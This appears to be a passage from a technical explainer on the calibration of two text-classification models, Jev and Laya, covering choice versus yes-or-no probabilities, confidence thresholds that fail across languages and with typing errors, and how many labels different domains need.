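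Choice probabilities also have a different meaning, because the options compete with one another. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) shows this with lists that contain several correct options. On three datasets, Jev's average probability for the second-best correct option was between 0.11 and 0.19, and it rose to between 0.66 and 0.71 when the best option was removed. Sharing the removed option's probability among the rest would account for most of this rise.

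A low Choice probability may therefore only mean that another option fits better. The customer who was charged twice and can't log in needs both the billing team and the account team, but a Choice question might give the account team a probability of only 0.26. A yes-or-no question is better for deciding whether to copy in the account team.

Jev's probabilities can be poorly calibrated on yes-or-no questions. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) tested Jev on 37 public datasets in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*. Its Choice answers were well calibrated, with a median ECE of 0.028. When they asked a separate yes-or-no question about each label, Jev gave "yes" too high a probability, and the ECE was 0.168. On a set of unfair contract terms, replacing the usual threshold of 0.5 with thresholds tuned on labelled examples raised F1 from 0.50 to 0.75. The probability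 of "yes" can also be too low. On a small set of attempts to manipulate a chat model, Jev ranked the texts very well but caught only half of the attacks at a threshold of 0.5.

These results don't contradict the *KITE* finding, because the two formats were tested on different datasets here, and several labels could be right at once in the tasks with one question per label. Where only one label can be right, dividing each label's probability by the total removes a general bias toward "yes", but it doesn't make the two formats agree. In the test by Li and colleagues, the average difference between them was 0.091 before this step and 0.096 after.

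Yes-or-no probabilities are also easier for a user to correct than Choice probabilities. All 4,320 yes-or-no answers in that test were between 0.01 and 0.99, so temperature and Platt scaling work on them directly. Choice answers often contain exact zeros, which temperature scaling can't correct. Denney and DiGiuseppe found that 14.8% of the probabilities from Choice and Score questions were zero.

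Trying both formats on labelled examples takes little work, because Jev can answer many questions about a text in one request. Sending all ten questions together changed its answers no more than sending the same request twice. Each format needs its own threshold, as TypeSafe also advises.

### A threshold set in English

In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Pedro Carvalho Brom audited Jev alongside Laya, an open model of the same type. Laya's code trains it with proper scoring rules, which reward accurate probabilities, but it was still miscalibrated on new data. On voice commands from MASSIVE, its multilingual version was overconfident in Portuguese (ECE 0.110), and another version was underconfident in English (ECE 0.232). Temperature scaling reduced the ECEs to 0.045 and 0.022, respectively.

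The audit is mainly about a promise a company might make about automation, such as that at least 95% of the answers it accepts without a human check are right. Brom chose a confidence threshold for Jev on English commands and applied it to translations of those commands in 51 other locales (combinations of a language and a region). The promise held in only 8 of them, even though Jev's ECE was between 0.009 and 0.030 in every locale.

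The threshold accepted more than 99% of the English commands, and 96.2% of the accepted answers were right, only 1.2 points above the 95% target. Jev's accuracy was 0.3 to 9.4 points lower in the other locales, with some of the largest drops in Javanese, Swahili, Khmer and Welsh. Every locale with a drop of 1.2 points or more missed the target.

A threshold can fail in this way even if every probability is right. Suppose Jev is perfectly calibrated and gives each command a confidence of either 0.99 or 0.60. If 92% of English commands get 0.99, accepting everything gives an accuracy of 95.9%. If only 80% of Swahili commands get 0.99, accepting everything gives 91.2%. Accepting everything worked in English only because few commands were uncertain. A threshold of 0.95 would give 99% accuracy on the accepted commands in both languages, but staff would have to handle the rest.

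Thresholds can also fail by chance when the new data come from the same source. A common method is to take the lowest threshold that reaches the target accuracy on a labelled sample. With this method, accuracy on new data fell below the target too often in 147 of 190 tests. This happened in none of the 190 with a stricter method, Learn then Test, which accepts a threshold only if there is strong statistical evidence that accuracy is above the target. Learn then Test needs at least 59 accepted answers in the labelled sample for a 95% target and 299 for a 99% target, even if all of them are correct. It usually leaves more work for people. It did not help when the language changed, and Jev again met the target in only 8 locales.

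Setting the threshold separately in each language works better, but a weak model then accepts very few commands. With Learn then Test, the original multilingual Laya met the guarantee in 35 of the 51 locales and typically accepted only 45 of every 1,000 commands.

### Typing errors

Thresholds set on clean text often failed for Jev when the text contained ordinary typing errors. Brom tested 12 conditions with typing errors, some of which also included swapped words, missing punctuation and missing accents, and the thresholds failed in 9 of them. With errors in 10% of the words, Jev's accuracy fell from 96.1% to 94.7% in English and from 95.0% to 93.9% in Portuguese.

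A version of Laya trained further on Portuguese commands was more accurate than Jev on clean text but lost more accuracy when the text contained errors. Its thresholds failed in 11 conditions. Adding errors to half of its training examples recovered about half of the lost accuracy in Portuguese without reducing accuracy on clean text.

A single typo could change Laya's answer even when its confidence was high. A search for the most damaging typo in each of 200 Portuguese commands changed 27.5% of its decisions. In English, the typo in "open temprature" made Laya label a weather request as a music request, although it had given the correct label a probability of 0.9993 before the change. The audit did not run this search on Jev.

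### Labels needed in other domains

The audit also covers four other kinds of text. The last column of this table shows how many labelled examples Laya needed in training to be at most 2 percentage points less accurate than Jev. These examples are for training a replacement for Jev, not for correcting its probabilities.

| | Jev's ECE | Labels Laya needed |
|---|---|---|
| Voice commands, Portuguese | 0.020 | 4,000 |
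| News headlines | 0.076 | 8,000 |
| Real and fake news, Portuguese | 0.087 | 250 |
| Political claims | 0.162 | more than 8,000, if any number is enough |
| Financial tweets | 0.171 | 250 |

Jev's ECE was more than eight times as high on financial tweets as on voice commands, which supports Molas's advice to measure calibration on one's own data. Laya's training helped most clearly on the tweets, where Laya was 92.6% accurate and Jev 72.8%.

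On fake news, Laya reached 98.1% accuracy, compared with 71.6% for Jev, but it relied partly on punctuation. Fake articles in this collection contain more exclamation marks and quotation marks than real ones, and removing all punctuation lowered Laya's accuracy by 34.3 points. A company whose articles don't have this pattern would gain much less accuracy from the same 250 labels.

Correcting probabilities takes fewer labels than training a model. With a temperature fitted on labelled examples from each domain, Laya's ECE was between 0.006 and 0.048. Even well-calibrated probabilities can't guarantee high accuracy when the text contains too little information. The political claims had six possible ratings, from true to false, and the models were given only the claim. Jev was right on just 45% of the 20 claims where it was most confident, and no method found a threshold that could guarantee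 even 90% accuracy.
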